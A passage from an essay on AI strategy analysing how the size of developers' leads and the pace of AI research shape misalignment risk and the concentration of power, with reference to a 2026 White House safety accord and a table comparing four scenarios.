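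One state could also control all the leading companies, in which case their rivalry would do little to limit its power. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord as written therefore left most of the control with the companies. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Binding rules could force a careless company to match the others' precautions. They would also give the government leverage over every major American developer at once if officials could apply them secretly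 or selectively.

Leading developers may be close to each other but far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic could be a month apart and both two years ahead of developers in other countries. Competition between them would protect American customers from either company, but a country with no comparable AI could still be at the mercy of both companies or of the American government.

This outer lead could help with safety. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, mainly China. American companies could then use their shared lead to be more cautious, provided they all slowed down together. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In Gan's main scenario, the leading country could stop for 12 months before its follower passed it, so gaining two years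 would probably require slowing down rather than stopping. The rest of the world would also have to stay well behind during that time, which is the same condition that makes joint dominance possible.

### Four combinations of lead and speed

Compared with the close and mostly human-driven competition of 2024, the two risks would probably change as follows.

| | Wide lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
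| **Slow research** | Misalignment risk falls, if the leader spends its extra time on safety. Power-concentration risk rises, if the lead lasts long enough to turn into economic, political or military power. | Misalignment risk changes little, if commercial pressure stays about the same. Power-concentration risk changes little, if the companies stay independent of one another and of any one state. |
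| **Fast research** | Misalignment risk rises, unless the leader chooses to slow down. Power-concentration risk rises most, if the leader keeps its best systems to itself and its government doesn't intervene. | Misalignment risk rises, unless rivals slow down together or their mutual checks improve as fast as their AI. Power-concentration risk rises little for any one company, but more for the leading group if outsiders can't keep up. |

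Fast research can raise misalignment risk whether rivals are close or far behind, because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. People need time to understand test results, and some faults appear only after a model has been in use for months. A developer with a wide lead can decide by itself to wait, but one in a close race needs its rivals to wait too.

If all developers slowed down, the leaders might give up very little. ABC News quotes Amodei's claim that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices relatively little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. His claim holds in the imitation model if everyone slows down in proportion. If a leader and its follower both drop from five times the old pace of research to twice the old pace, while copying stays at its original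 rate, the leader is still three months ahead and both have two and a half times as long to test each step. If only the leader slows down, the follower's own research is faster and it soon takes the lead.
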